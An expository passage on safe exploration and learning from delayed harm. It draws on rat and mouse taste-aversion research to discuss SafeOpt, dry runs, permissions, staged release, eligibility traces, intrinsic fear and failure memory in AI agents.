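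SafeOpt needs at least one safe setting to start from. Like the abstention algorithm, it assumes that the score changes by no more than *L* for each unit of distance. From the results so far, it calculates a range that very probably contains the true score of each setting. If the bottom of the range for a safe setting *x* is ℓ(*x*), then another setting *x*′ also counts as safe when

ℓ(*x*) − *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*

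Suppose that *h* and *L* are both 2, and that a setting of 10 scores at least 6. That leaves 4 points to spare, so any setting within 2 units is safe, and the algorithm may try anything from 8 to 12. If it tries 12 and finds that the score there is at least 5, it can go another 1.5 units, to 13.5. Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

1. Update the ranges and work out which settings are now safe.
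2. Among those, find the settings that might be the best and the ones whose results might enlarge the safe set.
3. Try whichever of these has the most uncertain score.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually comes close to the best one it can reach safely. There may be a better setting that it can't reach safely. For example, if the score falls below 2 between settings 15 and 17 and then climbs to a peak at 20, SafeOpt will never get from 10 to 20, because neither it nor any other method with the same information can show that anything beyond the dip is safe.

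The guarantee also requires extremely wide ranges. Each extends √β standard deviations either side of the estimate, where

β = 2*B* + 300γ × ln³(*t*/δ)

*B* and γ reflect how complicated the pattern of scores might be, *t* is the number of rounds, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Even if *B* is 0 and γ is 1, the range for 100 rounds and a 5% chance of failure extends about 363 standard deviations on each side, while statisticians commonly use two. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that unnecessarily wide ranges slow the algorithm considerably.

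Newer methods keep the basic design but relax some of its assumptions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) adapts it to different kinds of measurement error. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves that each trial is safe with high probability, but it too must start from settings known to be safe. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies the approach to mobile phone networks, where enlarging the safe set might mean testing an area with poorer coverage. The search ends when the algorithm can find no more safe settings or no possible improvement.

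*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) deals with environments where the outcome of a move is uncertain, and with objects whose properties are unknown. It keeps a cautious set of states that are safe even on a pessimistic estimate, and a hopeful set that also includes states that more information might show to be safe. SOOPER, the algorithm that switches to a cautious policy when its safety budget runs short, applies a similar idea to whole policies. Earlier methods often enlarged the safe set before working on the task, which can mean poor performance for a long time. Wendl and colleagues instead give the agent a bonus for visiting uncertain situations while it does the task, so its set of safe policies grows as it works.

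*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) avoids excessive caution by learning from its errors. After every trial, it adjusts its caution in proportion to

error − target

where the error is 1 if the result was unsafe and 0 if it was safe. With a target of 5%, one unsafe result raises the level of caution as much as 19 safe ones lower it. If nothing goes wrong for long enough, the algorithm becomes bolder until something does. That is a reasonable way to tune a machine that can take an occasional knock, but it is unsuitable where a single unsafe result could be irreversible.

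Like the abstention algorithm, all of these methods can fail when a small change has a large effect. An agent might clear out a server by deleting files more than a year old, then lower the age limit one day at a time while it watches for complaints. This could go well for months, until the limit drops from 31 days to 30 and the agent deletes the only copy of a monthly report just before someone needs it.

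### Dry runs and limited permissions

Software sometimes offers an agent a dry run, which lists what a command would do without carrying out even a small part of it. If the agent expects to delete 40 temporary files and the dry run lists 4,000, it learns of the mistake before deleting any files.

A dry run can show only the effects that the program can predict. It may list every file that a command would delete without showing that one of them is somebody's only copy. It may also be out of date if people add files before the agent runs the real command. An email has no useful dry run, because the program cannot predict what the recipient will do.

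Permissions limit the dose even when the agent is wrong about the danger. An administrator can let an agent read files without changing them, or delete files in one folder only. A limit on speed also helps, and its effect is easy to calculate:

greatest possible loss = actions allowed per hour × hours until someone notices

An agent allowed to delete 50 files an hour can destroy up to 50 if someone notices within the hour, but up to 1,200 if nobody notices for a day. As with a poison, the safe amount depends on how quickly the harm shows. The limit also doesn't protect the most valuable files, which could be among the first 50 deleted.

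### Releasing a system in stages

Developers can also limit how many people or machines a new system affects at first. Suppose a new clean-up command would destroy the data on 1% of a company's 10,000 servers, and nobody knows which ones. Running it everywhere at once would wipe about 100 servers. If the company tried it on ten servers, then on 100 more, then on the rest, stopping if any stage destroyed data, the average loss would fall to about 34 servers. Most of that loss comes from the 33% chance that the first 110 servers would all be unharmed and the company would go on to run the command on the rest. Adding a stage of 1,000 servers before the final one would reduce the average loss to about four.

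This works only if the company discovers each loss before it starts the next stage. Staged release reduces the number of people harmed, but anyone whose server is in the first stage still gets the full dose. It is therefore most useful when combined with something that reduces the harm to each person, such as a backup or a check before each action takes effect.

A health service could combine staged release with limited permissions. Suppose that it lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Physicians check the system's work less closely as the number of patients grows:

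| Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before approving it |
| 101 to 500 | Every decision, after the system has made it |
| After 500 | A sample each week |

Only the first stage can stop a bad prescription from reaching a patient. Suppose the system makes a certain mistake in one prescription out of 200, and physicians always recognise it. The mistake has a 39% chance of occurring among the first 100 patients, when a physician can still prevent the harm. It has a 52% chance of first occurring among the next 400, when a physician finds it only afterwards. In the remaining 8% of cases, it first appears when physicians are checking samples.

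A late check is more acceptable for a skin cream than for many other drugs, because a patient who develops a rash can usually stop using the cream and recover. The same schedule would be much riskier for a drug that could cause lasting damage after a single dose. The stages also depend on the number of patients, which is a poor measure of how long physicians have observed them. If 500 people enrolled in the first month, physicians would move to weekly samples before a side effect that takes two months to develop could appear.

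## Tracing a delayed harm to its cause

A rat that falls ill six hours after a meal may have since drunk from a puddle, explored a drain and eaten two more foods. Any of these might have made it ill, and the most recent is often not the cause. Working out which earlier action caused a later outcome is known as the credit assignment problem. A longer delay leaves more possible causes, and the rat cannot repeat the day without the puddle to see whether it still falls ill.

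In most experiments on learning, a delay of more than a few seconds between a signal and its consequence makes the link much harder to learn. Illness after eating is the main exception. Animals can learn to link a food to illness that comes hours later, often after a single experience, because they associate illness more readily with tastes than with sights or sounds, and more readily with new tastes than with familiar ones.

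### Tastes, lights and noises

The evidence that rats link illness to taste came from radiation research. In *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, Domjan (2015) recounts that the psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues noticed rats drinking less from plastic bottles in a radiation chamber than from glass bottles in their home cages. They suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight taste. When they flavoured the water with saccharin, a sweetener, the rats in the chamber drank far less.

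In 1966, Garcia and Koelling tested which events rats associate with which harms. The rats drank saccharin-flavoured water from a spout, and licking it set off a light and a noise. The researchers then made some of the rats ill with lithium or radiation and gave others an electric shock to the feet. After several sessions, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. Rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, while rats that had been shocked did the reverse.

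This reversal rules out two simple explanations. If rats just noticed tastes more easily, both groups should have avoided the taste more. If illness were just a stronger punishment than shock, the rats that had been ill should have avoided everything more.

But the experiment had no control groups, so the rats might not have linked the two events. Illness could also make rats wary of tastes for a while, and Miller and Domjan confirmed in 1981 that it does. Their rats avoided a new saccharin solution 35 minutes after a lithium injection, but not six hours after one.

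They then ran an experiment whose results this temporary wariness could not explain. In a single training session, each rat's licks produced either a light or the taste of saccharin, followed by either lithium or a shock. The next day, each rat received the other punishment, so all had experienced both. In a test four days later, the rats almost completely avoided a taste that had come before illness or a light that had come before a shock. They showed no sign of having learned from the other two pairings.

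Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the original paper. Some reviewers complained that the experiment used too many treatments, others that it used too few. Garcia's group repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shock again made rats avoid the size, and illness made them avoid the taste.

Whether people come to dislike a food's taste also depends on the kind of illness that follows. *Development of food aversions during illness* (Bernstein, 1994), a review of research on rats and people, describes a survey of people with food allergies. Those whose reactions included nausea came to dislike the taste of the food, while those who got hives or mouth sores avoided the food but still liked its taste.

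Linking illness to taste spares an animal from considering most of the day's events. It also leads to mistakes when the real cause has no taste, as when radiation made Garcia's rats ill and they then avoided their water.

### Delays of up to 12 hours

*A Tribute to James C. Smith in Celebration of His 90th Birthday* (Spector, 2019) describes a 1967 experiment in which Smith and Roll tested how long after a taste rats could fall ill and still learn to avoid it. Thirsty rats drank a new saccharin solution for 20 minutes, then received a dose of X-rays to make them ill between half an hour and 12 hours later. Rats in the 12-hour group still avoided saccharin somewhat, although the statistical evidence for that group was marginal. With sucrose, the longest delay that produced a clear aversion was six hours. Nobody has established why the two sweeteners differed.

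Other animals can learn after long delays, but less well as the delay grows. Burritt and Provenza (1991), in *Ability of Lambs to Learn with a Delay between Food Ingestion*, gave lambs a new food for five minutes and lithium chloride up to eight hours later. With a delay of two or four hours, the lambs ate less of the food after one dose. With a delay of six or eight hours, they ate less only after a second dose, twice as strong as the first.

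Animals can connect a taste with a later illness even if the taste doesn't linger in the mouth or stomach until the illness begins. Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, cite several studies showing this. It probably helps that few other tastes come between a meal and illness to confuse the animal. But that can't be the full explanation, because longer delays weaken learning even when the animal tastes nothing in between.

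Kalat and Rozin therefore asked why the link weakens at all. One possibility is that the memory of the taste fades. Another is that the rat gradually learns that the taste is safe, because time passes and nothing bad happens. To tell these apart, they gave rats a new solution on one of four schedules before poisoning them with lithium chloride:

- half an hour before
- four hours before and again half an hour before
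- four hours before
- 24 hours before

If the link weakens because memory fades, the rats that drank twice should have learned at least as strong an aversion as those that drank only half an hour before, since the second drink refreshed their memory. If rats instead learn that the solution is safe, the first drink should make the aversion weaker. The researchers ran the experiment four times, using three solutions and, in one case, shorter delays. Each time, the rats that drank twice learned a weaker aversion than those that had only the late drink. Their aversion was not significantly different from that of rats that had only the early drink.

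Very little experience is enough to make a taste familiar. In another experiment, rats drank a protein solution once, and three weeks later the researchers paired it with poison. These rats later drank more of the solution than rats that had never tasted it before the pairing. The single earlier drink reduced the aversion about as much when the pairing came three weeks later as when it came the next day.

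Exactly what the rats learn is less clear. They may learn that a taste is safe, or only that it predicts nothing, as animals do with sounds and lights that have no consequences. Rats can still learn some aversion to familiar tastes under suitable conditions.

Learning that a taste is safe can also mislead an animal when a poison acts very slowly. Rats poisoned six hours after drinking sucrose learned no significant aversion to it, so a food may still seem safe if its toxin takes a day to cause symptoms.

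### How a mouse brain bridges the gap

Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) followed this process in individual brain cells in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*. They gave mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid, which was new to some of them and which the others had drunk on each of the previous four days. About 30 minutes later, they injected the mice with lithium chloride. Two days later, the mice could choose between Kool-Aid and water. Those for which the flavour had been new strongly avoided it, but those that already knew it still preferred it to water.

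The main site of the link was the central amygdala, part of a deep brain region that helps animals learn about danger. The researchers recorded an average of 138 neurons there in each mouse and found this sequence:

1. While the mouse drinks, a new flavour activates 34% of the recorded neurons. The figures are 17% for a familiar flavour and 11% for water.
2. The new flavour also increases the activity of an enzyme called protein kinase A in this region for tens of seconds. A familiar flavour has little effect on the enzyme.
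3. After the mouse stops drinking, the neurons that responded to the flavour become much less active.
4. When illness begins, signals from the gut activate CGRP neurons, a group of hindbrain cells named after a molecule they produce. These cells reactivate the neurons for the new flavour and have only limited effects on those for water.
5. When the mouse tastes the flavour again days later, the neurons that the illness signal reactivated most strongly respond more than they did at first.

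The experiment also provided evidence against other plausible explanations for how the mice linked the flavour to the later illness. Recordings showed that the flavour neurons did not stay active until the mouse fell ill. The researchers also found no sign that illness activated a separate group of neurons that later joined the memory. They moved the mice to a different chamber after the drink, so the surroundings could not have reminded the mice of the flavour.

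Activating the CGRP neurons with light 30 minutes after a drink made healthy mice avoid a new flavour but not a familiar one. In mice without these neurons, lithium chloride no longer selectively reactivated the flavour neurons, and the mice learned less well.

The brain's response to a flavour that is not followed by illness also fits Kalat and Rozin's idea that rats learn a taste is safe. As a flavour became familiar to mice, fewer central amygdala neurons responded to it, and their activity became more like the response to water. Familiar flavours also strongly activated the lateral septum. When the researchers artificially activated that region while mice drank a new flavour, the mice did not learn to avoid it. However, the recordings compared flavours across days, so they do not show whether a new flavour becomes safer in the first few hours after a drink.

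The mechanism does not yet explain how the flavour neurons stay marked between the drink and the illness, because the enzyme's activity lasts far less than 30 minutes. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that the enzyme triggers longer-lasting changes that make the neurons easier to reactivate, but they did not show this. In The Transmitter's *'It must be something I ate' is hard-wired into the brain*, Timothy Behrens, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, says a major open question is how the illness signal targets the right cells. The article adds that the circuit may differ in primates.

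It is also unclear how precisely the illness signal singles out one flavour. The researchers compared the new flavour with water, not with a second new flavour from the same meal, so their results do not show how a mouse that had eaten two new foods would decide which one had made it ill.

### The same cells are needed during the drink

In *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety*, Jarvie, Ravi and colleagues (2025) found that CGRP neurons are needed while the mouse is drinking, as well as later, when illness begins.

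In each of two sessions, the researchers gave mice a new sweetener, sucralose, for 30 minutes and then injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill. In some mice, they used light to silence the CGRP neurons only during the drink. These mice did not learn to avoid sucralose, even though the neurons could work normally during the illness. Silencing had not changed how much they drank in the first session, so they had not tasted less of it.

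Recordings suggest that different CGRP neurons do the two jobs. When mice drank a liquid food, 23% of the recorded neurons quickly became active. In a separate test that combined the food with lithium chloride, the drug activated 43%, but only 4% responded to both the food and the drug. The silencing experiment affected CGRP neurons as a whole, so it shows when they are needed but not which ones.

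The two studies' findings are compatible if some CGRP neurons help register the flavour and others later signal the illness. Neither study tested how the first group affects the flavour neurons in the amygdala, so that part of the circuit is still unknown.

### Harmless foods that get the blame

Blaming a new food makes sense if new foods are the most likely cause of illness. Suppose a rat eats a new food and a familiar one. There is a 5% chance that the new food is toxic, a 0.1% chance that the familiar food has gone bad, and a 0.5% chance of illness from something else, such as an infection. If at most one of these can happen and the rat falls ill, there is about an 89% chance that the new food was responsible.

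If only one new food in 1,000 is toxic, the chance that the new food caused the illness falls to about 14%, so a rat that blames it will usually be wrong. Refusing the food may still be sensible, as with bitter foods.

Experimenters can easily produce such mistakes. In *Learned taste aversions in rats as a function of delay*, Green and Rachlin gave rats saccharin to drink and then spun them on a turntable. The rats later avoided saccharin, even when the spinning started nine hours after they drank it.

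Cancer treatment can have the same effect in people. For a 1978 study, Bernstein recruited children receiving chemotherapy that caused nausea or vomiting. Before treatment, some ate Mapletoff, an unusual ice cream flavoured with maple and black walnut, and others played with a toy, according to *Ingestive Classics*, a series from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior. Weeks later, the children who had eaten the ice cream before chemotherapy were much less willing to eat it again than children who had received only the ice cream or only the treatment.

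People develop strong aversions to foods they ate before chemotherapy or stomach flu, even when they know the food was harmless. Rats can develop aversions even if they are completely anaesthetised during and after a dose of a toxic drug. Bernstein notes that some researchers therefore think this learning depends on a fairly primitive process, which conscious knowledge does not override.

Doctors can sometimes use this error to protect a patient's normal diet. Mattes (1994), in *Prevention of food aversions in cancer patients during treatment*, studied 209 patients and gave some of them a "scapegoat", such as a fruit drink, before their first treatments. Patients who developed an aversion to the scapegoat formed 30% fewer aversions to foods in their normal diet. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of all patients given a scapegoat with those given none, because it selects the patients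 for whom the scapegoat worked.

### Familiar foods that escape it

The opposite mistake is to trust a familiar food that has become toxic. Zimmerman's mice kept drinking a familiar flavour even after it had preceded illness. The Kool-Aid was harmless, but if someone had added a tasteless toxin, the mice would have had the same experience and might have kept drinking it.

Rats show the same bias during long illnesses. Bernstein and Goehler implanted pumps that released lithium chloride into rats for eight days. Rats on a new diet ate much less and developed an aversion to it, while those on familiar laboratory chow ate nearly as much as usual and showed no significant aversion. Rats with tumours also developed a stronger aversion to a new diet than to familiar chow. When another food became available, the tumour-bearing rats that had been eating a new diet nearly doubled their intake, so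 part of their loss of appetite came from an aversion to a food that had not made them ill.

Pest controllers who prebait, putting out harmless food before adding poison, may also be exploiting this bias. Kalat and Rozin's results suggest that rats that survive the poisoned meal should be less likely to link their illness to the bait, because they have already eaten the same food without falling ill. The researchers did not test this with pest-control baits.

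### How machines assign credit

An AI agent faces the same problem when someone discovers that a file has been missing for three weeks. In that time, the agent may have run thousands of commands. It has one great advantage over a rat because its developers can keep an exact record of what it did.

Reinforcement learning has its own method for shorter delays. An eligibility trace is a number that shows how much credit or blame an earlier action should receive for what happens now. At every step, the agent multiplies all its traces by a decay factor *d*, which is less than 1, then adds 1 to the trace of the action it has just taken. When a result is better or worse than expected, the agent changes its estimate of each action's value by

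learning rate × (result − expected result) × trace

With *d* = 0.9, an action taken 100 steps before a disaster has a trace of only 0.00003, so it receives almost no blame. Slowing the decay by raising *d* to 0.99 increases that trace to 0.37, but it also increases the traces of all the other recent actions. Over a long run, the traces add up to nearly 100, so if each action was different, the one that caused the disaster still receives only about 0.4% of the blame.

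Another approach, replay, stores the agent's experiences and trains the agent on them again later, so a bad outcome can affect what it learns about earlier steps. In a simple method that passes information back one step at a time, a disaster at the end of a 100-step sequence takes 100 passes to affect the first step if the agent replays the steps in their original order, but only one pass if it replays them backwards. Replay resembles the reactivation of flavour neurons in the mice, but there the illness itself reactivates the relevant memory, whereas a basic replay system picks stored experiences at random.

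Developers of language-model agents often give one score to a whole attempt, which in the simplest form credits or blames every step equally. Over many attempts, the agent can still learn which command is harmful, because attempts that include it tend to score worse. But this is a poor way to learn about an irreversible error, since the error has to happen repeatedly. In Gallego's grid puzzles, the warnings marked the dangerous step, so the models did not have to find it themselves.

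Engineers can often find the cause directly in a log of the agent's actions. If the log records each file that a command deletes, an engineer can look up the missing file and find the command that deleted it. The log must record the effects of commands as well as their names, and the agent must not be able to erase it. Even a good log may not explain harm that happened outside the system it records, such as a customer leaving after reading one of the agent's emails.

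If several commands in the log could have caused the damage, engineers can rerun them on a copy of the system from before the damage. Suppose one of 1,000 commands was the cause and the commands do not depend on one another. The engineers can run half of them, see whether the damage appears, and keep halving the group that contains the cause until they find it, which takes about ten runs. This method is much harder if two commands caused the damage together, and it is impossible if no earlier copy exists.

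Permissions can narrow the search for a cause, just as linking illness to taste does for rats. A command that could only read files cannot have deleted one, so an engineer can rule it out even if it ran just before the file was lost. This filter is more reliable than the rat's because it is based on what each command was able to do.

### Giving new actions more of the blame

An agent could also copy the animals' bias against new things. A simple version would change the amount it adds to a trace from 1 to

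1 / (1 + *N*)

where *N* is the number of times the agent has taken that action before. Take the earlier example with *d* = 0.99, and suppose that the action 100 steps before the disaster was new, while the agent had taken each of the others 999 times. The new action's share of the blame rises from about 0.4% to 79%.

The formula leads to the same mistakes that the animals make. If the new action was harmless and a familiar command one step before the disaster caused it, the formula still assigns 79% of the blame to the new action. The familiar command's share falls from about 1% to 0.2%.

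Whether this bias would help AI agents overall remains an open question until someone tests it against ordinary eligibility traces. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that the enzyme activity in mice could act as a "biochemical eligibility trace", an idea borrowed from reinforcement learning, but neither they nor Jarvie and colleagues tested a machine version. The exploration bonus described at the start makes new options more attractive before the agent chooses, but it doesn't make them more suspect after something goes wrong.

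Engineers already follow a similar rule. When a working system breaks, they usually look first at what has changed. Which actions an agent suspects first again depends on how it describes each one. If it runs a familiar delete command on a live customer's files for the first time, it will suspect that run early only if its description includes the folder as well as the command's name.

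## Remembering one bad outcome and correcting mistaken avoidance

An animal that wrongly blames a food for an illness loses little if it soon tries the food again, but a great deal if it avoids the food for life. If the food did cause the illness, the animal should keep avoiding it. An animal often cannot tell from one bad experience whether it blamed the right food, so it matters how long the avoidance lasts and what can end it.

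### How long aversions last and how far they spread

A single upset stomach from a food in childhood may lead people to avoid that food even as adults, as *Another Example of Conditioned Taste Aversion* notes in introducing research on snails. Other aversions fade. For example, crocodiles trained to avoid toads later needed retraining.

An aversion can be very narrow. Rzóska's rats refused a bait that had made them ill but readily ate a new bait containing the same poison, according to *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse*. They had learned to avoid the food rather than the poison in it. Such a narrow aversion lets a rat keep eating harmless foods, but it doesn't protect the rat when the same poison is in another food.

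Worse illness makes an aversion spread to other tastes. In *Strong Aversive Conditioning Triggers a Long-Lasting Generalized Aversion*, animals learned to avoid saccharin after a moderate or strong dose of lithium chloride, which causes illness. After the moderate dose, any wariness of other tastes disappeared within a day. After the strong dose, animals still avoided salty water three days later, although it had never made them ill. One harmless drink of salty water weakened this wider aversion, but the aversion to saccharin stayed strong. An animal can therefore lose its aversion to similar foods without retrying the food it associates with illness.

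Fruit flies can remember that an odour was dangerous after forgetting which odour it was. *Differential conditioning produces merged long-term memory in Drosophila* exposed flies once to two odours and punished them during only one. Within a day, the flies could no longer tell the two apart. But when given a choice between either of these odours and a new one, they avoided the old one, and they still did so more than a week later. The flies were learning about odours, not food, so mammals with a taste aversion may not make the same mistake.

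### Extinction and relapse

If an animal keeps encountering the avoided taste without falling ill, the aversion usually weakens, which psychologists call extinction. Small differences in how the aversion began seem to have little effect on extinction. In *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association*, rats lost their aversion to saccharin in a similar way whether they had fallen ill one hour or three hours after drinking it.

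Extinction requires contact with the food, which an aversion prevents. In a laboratory, the experimenter can force contact by offering nothing else. In the wild, hunger can drive an animal back to the food, as it did when underfed starlings went back to eating toxic mealworms. Companions that eat the food can also draw an animal back to it. All of these influences can overcome justified aversions as well as mistaken ones.

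Extinction usually leaves the original memory intact. The animal learns that the taste is now harmless, and this new memory competes with the old one. The avoidance can return after a long gap, in a different place, or after another bout of illness. A rat that has gone back to eating a grain in one barn might therefore refuse it in the next. This relapse wastes food if the grain is harmless, but it may save the rat's life if someone poisons the grain from time to time.

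### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, explored how ordinary learning could make people and organisations reluctant to take risks or change, a reluctance researchers had often attributed to character or culture. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit even on a cold one.

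Suppose that a familiar food always yields 1 unit per meal. A new food yields 2 units in 80% of meals and causes a mild stomach upset that costs 1 unit in the other 20%. It averages 1.4 units, so it is the better food. An animal that doesn't know this might keep a running average for the new food and go on eating it until the average falls below 1:

- If the first meal is bad, the average is −1 and the animal drops the food. This happens to 20% of animals.
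- If the first meal is good and the second is bad, the average is 0.5 and the animal drops the food. This happens to another 16%.
- If the first four meals are good, it takes three bad ones in a row to make the animal give up.

In the long run, half of the animals that follow this rule drop the better food. Each then loses an average of 0.4 units per meal, or 400 units over 1,000 meals. None of them discovers the mistake, because eating the familiar food provides no information about the new one.

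The opposite mistake corrects itself. If the new food were really worth only 0.5 units per meal but began with a lucky run, the animal would keep eating it until the average fell. Denrell shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a bias remains even when learners cut back on an option they think is worse rather than dropping it. An animal that cuts back after a bad start takes longer to find out that it was unlucky. For example, a food might be worth 5 units per meal but average only 2 over the first four meals. Ten more typical meals would raise the estimate to 4.1, while one more would raise it only to 2.6.

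### People who avoid good beans

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, measured this kind of error with a computer game called BeanFest. In the first experiment, 88 students tried to survive in a world where the only food was beans that varied in shape and number of speckles. Eating a bean added or removed 10 units of energy, and every turn used up 1 unit. Students who refused a bean did not find out what it would have done.

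After three rounds with the same 36 beans, the students correctly identified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones. As the game went on, they ate fewer bad beans, but the share of good beans they ate hardly changed.

Missing information explains the students' poorer performance on good beans better than a stronger memory for bad outcomes does. In a version with 208 students, the researchers also showed half of them what each refused bean would have done. These students identified good and bad beans equally well, while the others again did worse on the good ones.

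The researchers then changed the points to make students more or less willing to try beans. When good beans earned students 10 points and bad ones lost them 2, they accepted 73% of the beans they saw. When good beans earned 2 and bad ones lost 10, they accepted 63%. The more willing group had a smaller gap between good and bad beans.

Students also tended to distrust beans they had never seen. In the first experiment, they judged about 61% of new beans bad when those beans were equally similar to known good and bad ones. This tendency persisted even among students who saw the results for every bean, so it must have a cause other than missing results. Fazio and colleagues concluded that people give more weight to a resemblance to something bad than to a resemblance to something good.

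More experience may not correct such beliefs. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) call a false belief that remains stable despite extensive experience a "learning trap". In their task, an item was harmful only if it had a particular combination of two features. For example, accepting a blue square might lose 1 point, while accepting any other item earns 1 and refusing an item earns nothing. Someone who meets a few blue squares may conclude that everything blue is bad. If they then refuse all blue items, every item they accept is good, so the rule appears to work perfectly.

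If both colours and both shapes are equally common, this person earns an average of 0.5 points per item, the same as someone who accepts everything. Someone who follows the correct rule earns 0.75. People who saw the results only for items they accepted tended to use only one feature, while those who saw every result tended to use both.

### When a second try is worth the risk

By avoiding a food, an animal can't learn whether its aversion is justified or mistaken, because it doesn't fall ill in either case. Whether it should test the food again depends on how likely the aversion is to be mistaken, how much the animal would gain from eating the food if it is safe, and how much harm a second illness would do.

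Let *m* be the chance that the food is harmless, *b* the extra benefit per meal if it is, *n* the number of meals left, and *h* the cost of another illness. If one retest settles the question, it is worthwhile when

*m* × *n* × *b* > (1 − *m*) × *h*

In an earlier example, a new food had an 89% chance of being the cause of an illness, so *m* is 0.11. With *b* = 0.2 and *h* = 10, a retest is worthwhile only if the animal has more than about 400 meals left. If toxic foods are so rare that the new food had only a 14% chance of being the cause, a retest is worthwhile with about nine meals left. A long-lived animal in a fairly safe environment should therefore retest many of the foods it avoids.

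If the retest could kill, the number of remaining meals again drops out. Let *k* be the chance that the retest kills the animal if the food is toxic, and let *a* be the value of each meal on the present diet. The condition becomes

*m* × *b* > (1 − *m*) × *k* × *a*

With *m* = 0.11, *b* = 0.2 and *a* = 1, the animal should retest only if *k* is below about 2.5%. Eating less reduces *k*, but a dose too weak to cause illness will make a toxic food seem safe, and the animal may lose a protective aversion.

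An animal or agent can also look for evidence without eating the food again. It can check whether the first illness had other likely causes, whether similar foods have proved harmless, and whether conditions have changed since.

### Learners that forget disasters

Some early deep reinforcement learning agents had the opposite problem. They learned to avoid a disaster, then forgot about it and caused it again. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied this in deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the long-term value of each action.

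Such a network typically trains on a store of recent experiences. Once the agent has learned to avoid a disaster, it stops adding examples of that disaster to the store, and the old ones eventually drop out. The network keeps changing to fit the remaining experiences, so its estimate for the dangerous action can rise again. A larger penalty for the disaster doesn't help once the examples are gone.

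Keeping every experience may not be enough either. If an agent stores a million steps, including one disaster, and its network trains on 32 randomly chosen steps per update, the network trains on the disaster about once every 31,000 updates.

The researchers used a game to demonstrate the problem. A player walks on a hill and earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. A standard agent quickly learned to stay on the hill. With further training, it began to move uphill all the time and kept falling off.

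Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the chance *F* of a disaster within a set number of steps. It trains on two permanent stores, one of states that came shortly before disasters and one of safe states, and draws half its examples from each. The main network then learns from the target

reward + best predicted future value − λ × *F*(next state)

Here λ sets the strength of the fear. In the hill game, λ was 40, so a 50% chance of disaster subtracted 20 from the target. A single turn could earn at most 1. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs.

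The warning also had to come early enough. Five steps' notice worked on the hill, but in a game about balancing a pole on a cart, the pole was already certain to fall five steps ahead, so the researchers used 20 steps. Simply replaying disasters more often did not help. Agents with intrinsic fear scored higher in all three Atari games tested, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often as standard agents.

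Intrinsic fear can prevent repeated disasters but not the first, because the danger store starts out empty. It can also make the agent avoid too much. Lipton and colleagues prove that the fear lowers average reward by at most λε, where ε is the fraction of time the best policy spends in the danger zone. With λ = 0.5 and rewards between 0 and 1, a best policy that spends 1% of its time there loses at most 0.005 per step. If it spends half its time in states that the agent has learned to fear, it can lose up to 0.25 per step.

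### When remembering harm pays

Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, simulated bodies and machines that wear out at rates not known in advance. Each could sense which activities damaged it. In one simulation, a floor layer whose knees hurt but who remembered only the previous day went back to heavy work an average of 6.6 times in a career. With a lasting memory, the floor layer never went back, and working life ended at an average age of 59.6 instead of 56.2.

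Memory also helped in a simulated fleet where each machine had a hidden weakness in one of eight kinds of work, and a third incident destroyed the machine. Trained agents with a lasting memory lost 15% of their machines, while those without one lost 53%. For a care robot that lifts patients, however, memory shortened the average service life from 323 months to 289. The robot could already calculate the strain of every activity from its motor signals, so remembering pain added no information and only made it avoid useful work.

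### Agents that keep notes on their failures

AI agents based on language models often learn from experience without changes to the model. After a task, the system stores a record of what happened or a short lesson and includes it in the model's input on later tasks. A stored lesson doesn't drop out of memory as old training examples do, but agents still repeat mistakes.

*DeepEdu-F* (2026) examined an agent that added lessons as it worked through 500 tasks. The agent failed 142 of them, and 115 of those failures (81%) resembled at least one later failure. Seventeen resembled at least 20 later failures. The researchers judged resemblance by comparing written descriptions of the errors. These counts do not show how many more failures the agent would have had without the lessons.

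Agents repeat themselves less when they are shown the right memory. *MemArbiter* (2026) tested a system that selects what to show the model before each decision. With this system, the agent repeated an earlier action in the same situation about 13% or 4% of the time, depending on how much text the memory could contain, compared with 25% to 39% for two other designs. However, *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) analysed failed attempts by GPT-5.4-mini and found that avoiding an action that had failed did not necessarily lead the agent to a better plan.

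Full records of failures can also hurt an agent's performance. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) paused a small model partway through simulated household tasks and added one to three failed actions, with their error messages, to its history, without changing anything in the simulated house. The success rate fell by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than when they added the same amount of neutral text. These failures were invalid commands that changed nothing, so the result may not apply to the record of a serious accident.

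Short lessons take up less space, but they can be wrong. When an agent fails after 50 actions, the system that writes the lesson has to guess which action was responsible, much as a rat that gets sick after a varied meal has to guess which food caused it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi et al., 2026) measured how often stored lessons made an agent fail tasks that it usually solved without them. With lessons from failed attempts only, this happened in 9.3% of such tasks in a crafting game and 9.4% in simulated science experiments. Some of these failures were probably due to chance, because when the researchers reran an agent without memory across all the study's tasks, it failed 9.7% of those it usually solved.

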